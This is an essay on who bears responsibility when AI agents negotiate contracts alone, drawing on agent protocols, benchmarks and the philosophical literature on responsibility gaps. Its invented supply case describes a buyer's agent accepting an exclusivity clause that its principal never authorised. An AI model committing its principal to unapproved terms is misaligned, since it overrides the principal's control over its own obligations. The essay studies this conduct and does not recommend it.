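# Who Decided? Responsibility for Deals That AI Agents Negotiate Without Human Oversight

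## How AI agents negotiate alone and what "who decided" can mean

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal through several steps without a person approving each one. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it negotiates for. When the principals on both sides of a trade use agents, the two systems can negotiate and close a contract that no person has read. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that the retailer Walmart has deployed agents from the company Pactum for low-value contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that the Chinese company Alibaba offers agents that negotiate prices with suppliers. In Project Deal, a trial by the AI company Anthropic, employees' agents traded real belongings with one another.

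When a deal that AI agents negotiated alone turns out badly, or just oddly, somebody will ask who decided on it. There are five competing answers: no one, the people behind the agents, the agents themselves, the two sides together, or whoever the law or the parties' agreement names. Choosing among them requires some knowledge of how these deals are made and some care about what "decided" means.

### From instructions to a signed deal

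A negotiation starts with the principal's instructions, which the model receives as a text prompt. These can be very brief. Users of OpenClaw, an AI agent that connects to a person's email, calendar and messaging apps, can tell it to "negotiate this vendor contract", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees*. Researchers usually write more. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, each prompt contains a reservation price, the worst price the principal would accept. A seller's agent must not accept less than that price or raise an offer it has already made. Liang and Xu gave their agents the profit formulas, the odds of high or low demand and the cost of delay, and let the models work out what to offer.

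A limit written in a prompt works only if the model applies it correctly, and weaker models often don't. The least capable group of models that Liang and Xu tested accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, while the most capable group never did. For the weaker models, they recommend an automatic profit check, run outside the model, before any contract takes effect.

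The agents next need a way to reach each other. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, is one widely supported protocol, or shared set of rules, for exchanging messages. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes how it works. An agent publishes a card, a small file at a fixed web address that lists its name, skills and contact methods. Another agent reads the card and opens a task, which has an identifier and a history and passes through fixed states such as "working", "input required" and "completed". The agents exchange messages within the task, but neither sees the other's model, memory, tools or plan.

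In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) point out that A2A delivers agents' messages but does not govern the negotiation itself. They propose adding a fixed set of moves (offer, counter-offer, accept, reject, disclose), rules about turns and when talks end, and software that checks each message before it reaches the other side. They ran 30 trials for each arrangement. With a fixed structure, the agents always reached agreement. In free conversation, they did so about 97% of the time with one model, after a correction for errors in the software that detected agreements, and 93.3% of the time with another. So when agents negotiate in free conversation, it can take some interpretation to tell whether they have a deal.

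In most designs, agents make formal moves alongside plain-language messages. An agent in *TERMS-Bench* replies with a decision (offer, accept or reject), a price, a message to the other side, and a private estimate of the other side's limit. Some agents also write out private reasoning. In one sample negotiation from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the seller's agent has a cost of $23.24 and the buyer's agent has a budget of $56. Offered $25, the seller's agent first writes in its private reasoning that this is below cost, then corrects the arithmetic, but still rejects the offer in the hope of more and asks for $35. The buyer's agent notes privately that $35 is well within budget, but replies that it can go no higher than $30. They settle at $30. The software removes the private reasoning before passing each turn to the other agent,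 so the seller's agent could not see that the claim was a bluff.

Liang and Xu found that pairs of models reached agreement in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations, after only 2.98 rounds on average. They deliberately left out the approval rules, escalation procedures and human sign-off that surround many commercial systems, so their results describe agents negotiating entirely alone.

Payment or performance follows acceptance. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by AI agents, provides for two kinds of approval. A user who is present reviews the final purchase and signs it. A user who will be absent signs a set of constraints in advance, called an "open mandate". The agent later assembles a specific purchase and signs it with its own cryptographic key, and the merchant's software must check the purchase against every constraint. In this second case, the user has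 signed only the constraints, not the purchase itself. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) makes the same distinction for ordinary consumers. Someone who asks an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes in spending it.

### A contract for a logo

In June 2026 two companies announced a contract that had gone through all of these stages. ClawBank sets up legal entities, bank accounts and digital wallets for AI agents, and Shodai makes software that tracks agreements and carries them out. According to the companies' account in Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai Say Two AI Agents Have Signed the First Ricardian Contract*, ClawBank's agents negotiated the scope, price, deadlines and acceptance terms, signed through a standard e-signature service, and linked the signed document to a smart contract, a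 program that performs agreed terms automatically. A Ricardian contract, introduced by Ian Grigg in 1996, is a single agreement meant to work as both legal prose and code. A trade article, *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents*, adds that the agents negotiated in plain language and that each was a company registered in Ohio.

The contract was for a logo, with one milestone for delivery. ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, denied that the deal was a scripted demonstration and said that the agents' only goal was to "find another legal entity, and buy or sell something". If that is accurate, Conder decided that there should be a trade, and the agents' exchange produced nearly everything else, including what to trade.

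The case is decent evidence that a deal of this kind can close, but it doesn't show much about hard bargaining, because both agents were ClawBank's and worked from one man's goal. The account also comes from businesses with a product to sell. Shodai's developer documentation is more modest than the publicity. In it, the company writes that its agreements "do not claim legal finality or fully autonomous enforcement" and that no value moves without authorised, signed inputs.

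### An invented supply contract

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer's purchasing manager instructs an AI agent to buy a supply of a component for no more than $60 a unit. A supplier's sales manager instructs another agent to sell the component for no less than $40. Any price between $40 and $60 is acceptable to both firms, and neither manager's instructions specify where in that range to settle.

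The supplier's agent opens at $58 and the buyer's agent at $44. After a few rounds they stand at $54 and $50. The supplier's agent then offers $52, on condition that the manufacturer buys this component from nobody else for two years, and the buyer's agent accepts. Neither firm had mentioned exclusivity to its agent. The agents sign and deliveries begin. The purchasing manager finds out about the clause months later, when she tries to order from a second supplier.

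The question of who decided on "the deal" covers at least five choices. Somebody at each firm chose to use an AI agent. Somebody also chose which agent to use, and with it whatever bargaining habits the model had from its developer (the company that trained the model or built the agent from it). The two managers chose the limits. People had made all three of these choices before the first message went out. The other two, the price of $52 and the exclusivity clause, came out of the exchange between the agents. People had set limits on the price, but nobody had set any on exclusivity.

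The buyer's people clearly decided on the $60 ceiling. It is arguable whether they decided on the $52 price, and hardest to argue that they decided on the exclusivity clause. A signed mandate like AP2's would not have changed this by itself. Software that checks a purchase against a price ceiling would accept the $52 price, but it would not check for exclusivity unless someone had anticipated the issue and written a constraint for it.

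### What it is to decide

Philosophers give "decision" a fairly exact meaning when it concerns what to do rather than what is true. *Deciding as Intentional Action* (Shepherd, 2014) quotes Alfred Mele's account, on which to decide to do something is to actively form an intention to do it. On his account, the act is momentary. Deliberation may lead up to it but is not part of it, and the intention forms in the act itself. *Free Will Lexicon*, a glossary for free will researchers by Haggard, Mele and colleagues, describes a choice as an act of selecting or settling on a course of action, and says that someone who intends to do something is at least temporarily settled on doing it.

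To decide is to form an intention that settles an open question about what to do. One of Shepherd's examples is Harry Truman, who near the end of the Second World War had to choose between dropping atomic bombs on Japan and sending American troops to invade. The question was open until Truman settled it by forming an intention to do one or the other.

The definition excludes cases where no question is open. Haggard and colleagues observe, for example, that people typically unlock their own front doors intentionally without having chosen to. It also excludes matters that are settled without anyone forming an intention. If the supplier's factory burns down, the manufacturer will not be buying there, even though nobody decided against it.

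Some philosophers doubt that forming an intention is an action. Before Truman decided to bomb, he could intend to decide what to do, but he had no intention to bomb that could have guided him towards that decision. So it is hard to see what gives people control over what they decide at the moment of deciding. Galen Strawson concludes that most decisions are rational reflexes which some people experience as actions. Wayne Wu is open to a similar view, that deciding is only the automatic end of a longer process of deliberation. Shepherd disagrees, arguing that people control what they decide through skilled deliberation, especially through attention, up to and including the moment of deciding.

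This old dispute bears on deals between machines. If Strawson is right, most human decisions are the output of an automatic process, just as an AI agent's acceptance of a deal is. Anyone who claims that people can decide and AI agents cannot would then need another ground for the distinction. One candidate is that people have intentions and models do not. But philosophers disagree about what intention is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deep opposition between accounts that treat intention as a mental state which explains action and accounts that do not.

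A single decision also differs from a standing policy. A person can intend to walk home this evening, or can have what the Encyclopedia's discussion of intention calls a general practice of getting home on foot, which is not directed at any particular walk. Principals who use AI agents mostly have general intentions. These still matter, because *Rational Planning Agency* (Bratman 2017) holds that prior and partial plans settle practical questions. However, it is hard to tell how much a given plan settles.

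Suppose the purchasing manager had written, "Accept the first offer at or below $55." Her rule and the supplier's offers would together have fixed the price, so she could fairly say that she had decided on it in advance. A ceiling of $60 rules out only prices above $60. It leaves $41, $52 and $59 all open, so something other than her plan has to determine the price.

### Four senses of "who decided"

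In everyday speech, "who decided?" is often a question about choice, control, answerability or liability rather than about who formed an intention. People rarely need to separate these because in simple cases they mostly point to the same person. A purchasing manager who haggles over the telephone and agrees to $52 has chosen the price, could have refused it, and is the person her director will ask about it. Only liability falls elsewhere, since the firm has to pay.

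The first sense of "who decided" is whose choice settled the matter. This is the strict sense, and the definition above applies to it directly. In the invented case, the purchasing manager settled the ceiling but not the clause, which she had never considered. If anyone's choice settled the clause, it was that of one or both of the AI agents, provided that they can form intentions.

A person can have control over an outcome without having chosen it. Philosophers commonly set two conditions for responsibility. The control condition is that the person had enough control over the outcome, and the knowledge condition is that they knew, or could have been expected to know, what they were bringing about. Causing an outcome is not enough to make someone responsible for it. Haggard and colleagues give the example of a one-year-old who breaks a plate, whom few people would hold morally responsible.

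Their glossary also defines indirect control in a way that suits delegation well. A person had indirect control over an action if they could have done something earlier that would have led to a different action, and could reasonably have foreseen that it would. A very drunk driver who hits a pedestrian may have had indirect control, because they could have chosen not to drink.

The purchasing manager had this kind of indirect control over the price, because a ceiling of $50 would have prevented the deal at $52. Her control over the clause is less clear. She could have prevented it by forbidding her agent to accept any term she had not listed. But sensible people will disagree about whether she could reasonably have foreseen that an agent sent to buy components would give up the freedom to buy them elsewhere, and the answer may change as such clauses become familiar. Where nobody meets both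 conditions, some philosophers speak of a responsibility gap.

A person is answerable for a decision if others can properly ask them to give reasons for it. The manager's director may well ask her about the exclusivity clause. She can explain why she used an agent and set its limits as she did, but she has no reasons to give for the clause itself, because she never weighed it.

Finally, "who decided?" may be a question about whom the contract binds. A liable party must pay or perform under the law, whether or not it was at fault, and a firm can be liable for a term that none of its staff chose. In many legal systems, this is possible because rules of attribution treat an automated system's output as the act of a particular person. Engineers' use of the word "agent" for software does not create this liability, because an agent in law is a person who has agreed to act for another, under that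 other's control, and whose acts can bind them.

The technical protocols do not fill the gap either. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026), a draft proposal for contracts between AI agents, observes that existing specifications cover agents' identity, delegated authority, records of actions and payments, but that none of them requires a party who fails to deliver to compensate the other side. AP2's documentation lists accountability for a mistaken or fraudulent purchase among the questions that today's payment systems cannot resolve, because they assume that a person clicks "buy".

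### When the question has no answer

The claim that no one can tell who decided on a contract like the manufacturer's could mean several different things.

If nobody can tell who decided, the evidence might be gone. For example, somebody at the supplier may have added a line to the prompt about seeking long commitments, and the firm may have since overwritten the prompt. The question would still have a true answer, but nobody could recover it. Better records would prevent this if the firm started keeping them early enough.

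People may also seem to disagree about who decided because they mean different things by the question. The manufacturer's lawyer says that the manufacturer agreed to exclusivity, and the purchasing manager says that nobody there did. Both can be right if the lawyer is talking about liability and the manager about choice. In that case, they need to clarify which question they are asking, because more evidence would not help them.

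A third possibility is that the question has no answer, even when the records are complete and the wording is clear. Suppose that every message is on file, that everyone uses "decided" to mean "made a choice", and that AI agents can make choices. We could still ask which of the two agents decided on $52. The supplier's agent named the figure and the buyer's agent accepted it. The price required both steps, and there may be no further fact that favours either agent. An arbitrator could still pick one, for example by a rule that whoever accepts an offer decides, but this would create an answer for practical purposes rather than discover one that already existed.

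The remaining case is a question that takes something false for granted. *Questions* (Cross and Roelofsen, 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel's definition, by which a question presupposes a statement if and only if the statement's truth is logically necessary for the question to have a true answer. The question "Who was President of the United States in 1978?" presupposes that there was exactly one President that year. A reply that denies the presupposition is a "corrective answer". Most theorists do not count corrective answers as direct answers, which in this example would supply a name.

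"Who decided on the exclusivity clause?" presupposes that someone did. If no one formed an intention that settled the matter, "no one" correctly rejects that presupposition. Unlike "I don't know," this answer is informative about how the clause came about, and the asker learns, for instance, that there is no point in searching the firm for an employee who wanted exclusivity. Similarly, "Which of the two firms decided?" presupposes that only one did, which is wrong if they decided together.

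"No one" therefore means something different from "nobody knows" and "there is no fact of the matter". It may also be true in one sense of "decided" but not in another, since the law can bind the manufacturer to a clause that no one chose. Like any other answer, "no one" needs an argument. To show that no one chose the clause, one must show that neither the managers nor the AI agents formed an intention that settled it. That is easy for the managers, who had never thought of exclusivity. For the agents, it depends on whether a system built on a language model can have intentions at all.

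## The view that no one decided

If neither manager thought of exclusivity, and software cannot be blamed for anything, it seems that no one is responsible for the clause. Philosophers have made this kind of argument about other machines. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) applies it to machines that learn, and *Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) applies it to weapons that choose their own targets. Both papers are about responsibility, mostly blame, rather than who formed an intention, so their argument bears most directly on "who decided?" in the sense of control. It is a separate question whether the argument also shows that nobody made a choice.

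### The responsibility gap argument

The argument has three premises. First, people are responsible for an outcome only if they meet both the control condition and the knowledge condition. Second, the people behind an autonomous machine failed to meet at least one of these conditions for the outcome in question. Third, the machine itself cannot be responsible. If all three are true, no one is responsible.

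Matthias drew the control condition from the way people treat ordinary machines. An operator who learns from the manual what a machine will do takes over responsibility from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Sometimes neither the operator nor the manufacturer has control. Matthias imagined a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute delay on the radio signal. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss.

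Now suppose the vehicle steers itself and learns from each stretch of ground which terrain is easy to cross. It falls into a hole again, but the operator gave no command that led it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias made the same point about a lift that learns traffic patterns and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will be short on average, but Matthias held that a statistical fact does not establish who is responsible for a particular failure.

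Sparrow's example is an aircraft, directed by AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns will make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compared blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out, but the officer's orders did not determine whom it attacked. The only remaining candidate is the aircraft itself, but Sparrow argued that being responsible means being a fit object of praise or blame, and so of reward or punishment. Punishment requires suffering, and it is hard to imagine a machine suffering in a way that would move us.

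The argument applies easily to the invented supply contract. The purchasing manager did not know that her agent would trade away the right to buy elsewhere, the developer had never heard of her firm, and neither agent can suffer for what it did.

Sparrow's final conclusion applies less well to commerce. He held that autonomous weapons are unethical because, in a just war, someone must be responsible for every death. Commerce has no comparable rule, so a firm can tolerate a few bad contracts that are nobody's fault, much as it tolerates losses from bad weather.

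### A counterpart that no principal can inspect

Matthias observed that as designers lose influence over a learning machine, its surroundings gain influence. The lift's behaviour, for example, comes to depend on who rides in it. A negotiating agent's surroundings include another agent, which is harder to predict than lift passengers because, unlike them, it is trying to get good terms for the other side. The purchasing manager could neither instruct the supplier's agent nor inspect its workings, and under a protocol like A2A, her own agent could not see its model, memory or plan either.

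So even if she had understood her own agent perfectly, she could not have predicted what deal she would get. She could have run it a thousand times against practice sellers and learned how often it accepts terms she never mentioned, but she still would not have known what this supplier's agent would propose. The sales manager had the same problem with the buyer's agent.

The second agent makes much less difference to what she could prevent. Nothing the supplier's agent wrote could bind the manufacturer until her agent accepted it, so an instruction to reject unlisted terms would still have worked if her agent had followed it. Bargaining between two agents therefore strengthens the argument about knowledge more than the argument about control.

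The argument also depends less on learning when it is applied to negotiation. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed while it negotiates, so Matthias's worry about machines that rewrite their own rules may not apply. The deal is still hard to predict, because each message depends on the one before and half of them come from a stranger's system.

### Four kinds of gap

One kind of responsibility for a deal can be missing even when the others are present. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four such gaps.

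A culpability gap exists when something goes wrong and no one can legitimately be blamed, because no one had the necessary intention, knowledge or control. One example is a crash involving an automated car. The driver, the carmaker, several software firms, the other drivers whose data trained the system and the regulators all play some part, but perhaps none of them could have predicted or prevented the crash. Matthias and Sparrow wrote about this kind of gap.

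A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their own conduct to one another. A doctor who relies on an AI system may be unable to tell a patient why she made a diagnosis. The purchasing manager is in the same position, because she has no reasons to give her director for the exclusivity clause. This failure of answerability can happen even when nobody has done anything wrong.

Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain their decisions to citizens. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how discretion over decisions such as welfare benefits has moved from officials who met claimants to programmers and data analysts. These specialists often work for private contractors, and outsiders can rarely examine what they do. A public hospital that bought supplies through AI agents might owe citizens an explanation of its purchases, whereas a manufacturer buying components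 would not.

The last kind, the active responsibility gap, exists when people who design or use AI are unaware of their duty to prevent future harm, or are unable or unwilling to fulfil it. One example is a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that reducing her product's harm to users is not her job. A purchasing manager who never asks what her agent might sign away has a milder version of the same fault. In both cases someone is responsible, and the remedy is to make her aware of her duty.

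Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that culpability gaps are older than learning machines. Large bureaucracies and companies have long caused harms to which many people contributed a little and for which nobody was clearly to blame, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. This undermines Matthias's claim that the gap is new, but it does not show that the gap is unreal.

Some philosophers accept that there are gaps in responsibility but don't think they are a serious problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society can accept AI failures under similar conditions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI. That seems right for negotiating agents. Engineers have standards for the load on a bridge, but there is no agreed standard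 for how many terms a careful buyer should forbid before sending an agent to negotiate.

### Did the people really lack control and knowledge?

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, offers a counterexample to the control premise. A driver who knows she has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car, but few people would deny that she is responsible, because she knew the risk, weighed it and chose to drive. The chapter applies the same reasoning to users of autonomous cars and weapons, who cannot know when or where an accident will happen but can foresee what kinds might.

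Matthias could reply that being responsible for taking a risk is different from being responsible for the injury, and that the driver is responsible only for the risk. He similarly wrote that a manufacturer who sells learning lifts without a proper warning may be responsible for that, but that this is "a different point" from responsibility for what a lift does on a given day. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't seem to excuse the driver, since most of us would hold her responsible for the cyclist's injury as well as for setting out.

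Sparrow considered a version of this objection too. Officers who fire long-range artillery accept that some shells will land off target, and they remain responsible when they do. He answered that an autonomous weapon differs from a shell because it chooses its target. He held that when an agent acts on its own ends, no one else can be responsible for what it does.

This principle is too strong. A director who appoints a buyer known to take bribes is partly to blame for the bribes, even though the buyer takes them freely. The principle also fits negotiating agents badly, because their goals come largely from their instructions. The buyer's agent was trying to buy components below $60 because the manager had told it to.

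Child soldiers are a harder case, and philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from them. Sparrow thought children are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to answer for what they do. When they kill civilians, he concluded, no one is responsible. According to the handbook chapter, most people would probably hold the officer responsible. That view is more plausible, but it may have little bearing on commerce, because sending a child into battle is already a grave wrong, while there is nothing wrong with sending software to buy components.

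The knowledge condition gives the gap argument better support. The handbook chapter grants that a gap may remain where the consequences are unforeseeable, but whether they were foreseeable depends on how specifically we describe them. The purchasing manager could certainly foresee that her agent might agree to something she disliked, but she could hardly have foreseen two years of exclusivity in return for a price of $52. The chapter describes outcomes broadly, such as hitting a cyclist, and a fairly broad description seems reasonable for this contract too. Exclusivity is an ordinary commercial term, and a purchasing manager ought to know about it much as a driver ought to know about collisions. The case for a gap would be much stronger if the agents had invented a kind of obligation that nobody in the trade had seen before.

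Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define a responsibility gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human being can be blamed for it. They argue that there are no such gaps. In their view, some supposed examples are accidents, for which blame is out of place. In others, a human being is indirectly to blame, for an earlier choice.

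The exclusivity clause may well be an example of the former. The supplier's agent asked for something that suppliers often want and gave a lower price in return. The manufacturer regrets the result, but that does not make the bargain a wrong. If the clause is such an example, there is no responsibility gap on Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's definition, even if no one is responsible for the clause.

### The machine's part in the argument

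The premise that machines cannot bear responsibility is hard to dispute for present systems, at least if bearing responsibility means being fit for punishment. The handbook chapter agrees with Sparrow that blame must be able to affect a responsible party, but adds that this is not enough. Dogs feel pain, but we do not hold a dog responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail. The chapter leaves open what future machines might feel.

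But a system that cannot be blamed might still be able to choose. Matthias attributed the self-steering vehicle's fall to "a decision taken by the machine's control software itself". Sparrow specified that the aircraft decided to bomb the soldiers, with reasons and full knowledge of the situation. In both examples something decided, but no one could be held responsible.

The gap argument therefore cannot show that no one chose the exclusivity clause unless it adds the premise that AI agents cannot form intentions. Adding that premise weakens Sparrow's version, which excused the commanding officer because the weapon really chose its own targets. If software never chooses anything, the weapon is more like artillery, and the officer is responsible for where it strikes. So the claim that no one chose removes one of the main reasons for claiming that no one is responsible. Matthias's version avoids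 this problem because it relies on the machine being unpredictable, not on its having goals of its own.

### Being responsible and being held responsible

All of this assumes that we establish whether people meet certain conditions before asking whether to blame them. Some philosophers reverse the order. In a 1962 paper, Peter Strawson put reactions such as resentment and gratitude at the centre of responsibility. On a strong reading of that paper, being responsible is nothing more than being someone people tend to react to in these ways.

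Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that this old disagreement underlies the new one about AI. Of the seven authors whose work they examined, all who believed in responsibility gaps assumed that being responsible comes first and that holding responsible should follow it. None of those who started from our practices of holding people responsible believed in gaps, though Oimann and Tollon allow that someone could in theory do both.

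If responsibility depends on conditions such as control, everyone involved may fail to meet them. If it depends on practice, we have to look at how people respond to bad deals. When a director reproaches the purchasing manager and colleagues think the reproach fair, their responses would be part of what makes the manager responsible.

A well-known weakness of the practice-based view is that small children would not become responsible even if most people began to blame them. The view's defenders usually answer that a reaction must also be fitting. But the manager's control and knowledge seem relevant to whether reproaching her is fitting, so the gap argument may return in another form. Oimann and Tollon take no side on whether gaps exist, but their finding shows that people who disagree about the contract may agree on every fact about it.

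Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, considers the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes dividing it into two more precise ones. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A control misalignment occurs when control is not where it ought to be. The second concept fits the contract well because, regardless of who, if anyone, is to blame, the manufacturer ought to have had control over whether it gave up its other suppliers, and it didn't.

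Veluwenkamp and Hindriks had made a similar proposal under the name "control gaps". They hold that there is a duty to close these gaps, for example through human control or safety engineering. This moves the discussion from blame to prevention, which is probably where a firm should want it, but it does not answer the original question of who was responsible for the clause. On that question, Kiener holds in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, the opposite of Matthias's view.

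### The Accountability Incompleteness Theorem

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) try to replace philosophical argument about responsibility gaps with a proof. They present a theorem that, once AI agents are autonomous enough, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can meet four reasonable requirements.

They model a group of people and AI agents as a network, with an arrow from one member to another wherever the first's output influences the second. The theorem concerns loops in this network. Their hospital example has a loop of three members: a diagnostic system passes its findings to a system that recommends treatment, a physician reviews the recommendation, and the physician's updates go back to the diagnostic system.

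Each AI agent's autonomy score is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, executive autonomy, is the probability that the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. The second, epistemic autonomy, measures how independent the agent's beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent with an executive autonomy of 0.25 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.70 scores 0.175. A is the lowest score of any AI agent in the loop, and n is the total number of humans and AI agents in it.

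The four requirements, which Tibebu and Shemtaga call axioms, apply to each member's share of responsibility for each type of outcome:

- Attributability: a member has a share only if its action had some causal effect on the outcome.
- Foreseeability bound: a member's share is no larger than the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member's share reaches some fixed minimum.
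- Completeness: the shares add up to exactly 1.

The proof is short. Tibebu and Shemtaga first argue that every such loop produces some type of outcome on which only the loop's members have any effect. By attributability, nobody else can have a share in it. They then argue that every member's ability to predict this outcome depends on at least one AI agent whose behaviour is partly hidden, so that no member can give the outcome a probability above 1 − A. By the foreseeability bound, no share can exceed 1 − A either. The n shares together can therefore come to no more than n(1 − A). But completeness requires them to come to 1, so

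n(1 − A) ≥ 1, which means that A ≤ 1 − 1/n.

If A is above 1 − 1/n, the requirements contradict one another, even without non-vacuity. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for a loop of three and 0.9 for a loop of ten.

Suppose a loop has one person and two AI agents, and A is 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.67. Each member's share can be at most 0.2. The three shares then total at most 0.6, so at least 0.4 of the responsibility belongs to no one.

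The hospital loop, at 0.175, is far below its threshold. An invented trading system, also with a loop of three, scores 0.621, just below the threshold. When Tibebu and Shemtaga raise its autonomy to 0.7, a tenth of the responsibility cannot be assigned to anyone. They add that audits and oversight boards cannot help while autonomy stays the same, because these change how people assign responsibility, not what anyone could have foreseen. They also ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated networks, and the shortfall appeared exactly where the formula predicts. They acknowledge that this tests the model's internal consistency, not whether it describes real systems.

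### Problems with the theorem

The theorem does not apply to the supply contract, because it requires a loop that contains a human, and the only loop in the invented case runs between the two AI agents. The managers sent instructions and received nothing back until the deal had closed. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that a network without a mixed loop of humans and AI can always satisfy their axioms, however autonomous its agents are. This nearly reverses Matthias and Sparrow's worry, because on their account people who take no part in a negotiation leave no responsibility gap, while a manager who reads each offer and adjusts her instructions might help create one.

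Perhaps someone could extend the theorem to loops of AI agents alone, but its foundations would need repair first, mainly because of the foreseeability bound. Suppose an employer throws a fair die to choose which of six employees to dismiss. She acts alone, with no AI and no loop. Whichever number comes up, its probability was one-sixth, so the bound limits her share of responsibility for that employee's dismissal to one-sixth. Under the axioms, the other five-sixths would belong to nobody, even though she is plainly responsible for all of it.

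The example also contradicts the claim that networks without mixed loops are always safe. To show that the axioms can be satisfied below the threshold, Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, but in the employer's case they add up to one-sixth.

A defender might answer that the six dismissals are one type of outcome, "somebody loses their job", which had a probability of 1. The employer would then be fully responsible. But the same reply applies to AI agents. If we count every contract with an unwelcome extra term as one type of outcome, its probability may be high and the gap may shrink or vanish. The size of the gap then depends on how we choose to sort the outcomes, which is the problem of broad and narrow descriptions again.

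Two steps of the proof also look faulty. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that outsiders have no effect on the critical outcome because their actions do not change the rules the loop's members follow. But the same rules give different results for different inputs. If the purchasing manager had set a ceiling of $45 instead of $60, her agent could have followed the same rules and there would have been no deal at $52. The proof would clear her of responsibility for a price she could have prevented.

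The other faulty step is inferring low probability from limited information. Someone who knows very little about an AI agent's private state can still predict the outcome well if that outcome is common. Liang and Xu's models, for example, almost always reached agreement, so anyone who knew that could predict a deal with near certainty, regardless of the models' autonomy scores.

Finally, completeness treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to divide, like the cost of a meal. The law does not always do so. Under joint and several liability, each defendant is liable for the whole of an indivisible harm, and the victim can recover all of it from any one of them. With two defendants, the shares would add up to 2 instead of 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this doctrine in support of completeness because it leaves no part of the harm uncovered. But it does so by dropping both the fixed total and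 the cap on each share. Moral responsibility may work the same way. When two people together push a car off a cliff, it is natural to hold each responsible for the loss of the whole car rather than half of it.

A more limited result remains. A scheme that limits each party's share of responsibility to what that party could foresee, and also requires the shares to add up to 1, will fail whenever nobody could foresee very much. That failure is a reason for a firm to choose a different scheme, but it is not evidence that responsibility has disappeared.

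### "No one is responsible" and "there is no answer"

The handbook chapter separates a responsibility gap from two cases that resemble it. If you step in chewing gum, whoever dropped it is to blame, but you will never find out who it was. Several people were to blame when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off the Belgian coast in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, but it was very hard to work out how much blame each deserved. Better information would help in both cases, but not in a true responsibility gap, because nobody is to blame.

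"No one is responsible" is a definite answer, and it can be false. Anyone who gives it about the exclusivity clause must hold that the purchasing manager could not reasonably have foreseen such a term, that nobody else on either side could have, and that the AI agents cannot bear responsibility. If any of these claims is false, someone may be responsible.

Saying that the question has no answer is different from saying that no one decided. "Could reasonably have foreseen" is vague and, like "tall" or "late", has borderline cases. A manager whose agent had agreed to exclusivity the week before could clearly have foreseen it, while a manager using the first such agent ever sold perhaps could not. If our purchasing manager falls between these cases, there may be no fact about whether she meets the knowledge condition, and so no fact about whether she is responsible. It would then be a mistake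 to say that no one is responsible.

The difference matters to her director. If no one is responsible, he can treat the clause as an accident, and he would be wrong to reprimand her. If the question of who is responsible has no answer, he has learned that the firm never settled what a careful user of an AI agent must rule out. That doesn't show she is innocent, but he can settle the standard before the next negotiation.

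## The view that the people behind the AI agents decided

On the view that people decided, the purchasing manager made her decision when she wrote her instructions. By setting a ceiling of $60 and letting her agent accept anything below it, she decided to accept any deal of that kind, without deciding its details. Her agent only found out which of these deals the supplier would accept. Similarly, a director who lists the terms that his firm's AI agents may never accept is deciding about contracts that do not exist yet. This view fits well with the legal scholar Deborah DeMott's position that AI agents are tools in law.

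Defenders of the view can admit that the manager never thought about $52. People often decide things without considering each one individually. For example, someone who resolves never to lend money to relatives has already decided to refuse a cousin who later asks for a loan.

### Deciding by policy

*Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998) studies strategies that people adopt in advance to avoid an ordinary decision later, or to make it easier. Some settle much more in advance than others. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles nearly everything, while a standard, such as a ban on "excessive" speed, leaves substantial work to whoever applies it. Delegation may require very little thought from the person who delegates, but someone else then has to make the decision.

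The purchasing manager's ceiling ruled out prices above $60, but she delegated the choice among lower prices. This is a difficulty for the view that people decided the price, because delegating a decision means passing it on without making it. If the price was still open when she handed over the negotiation, and only the AI agents dealt with it after that, then it seems either the agents decided it or nobody did.

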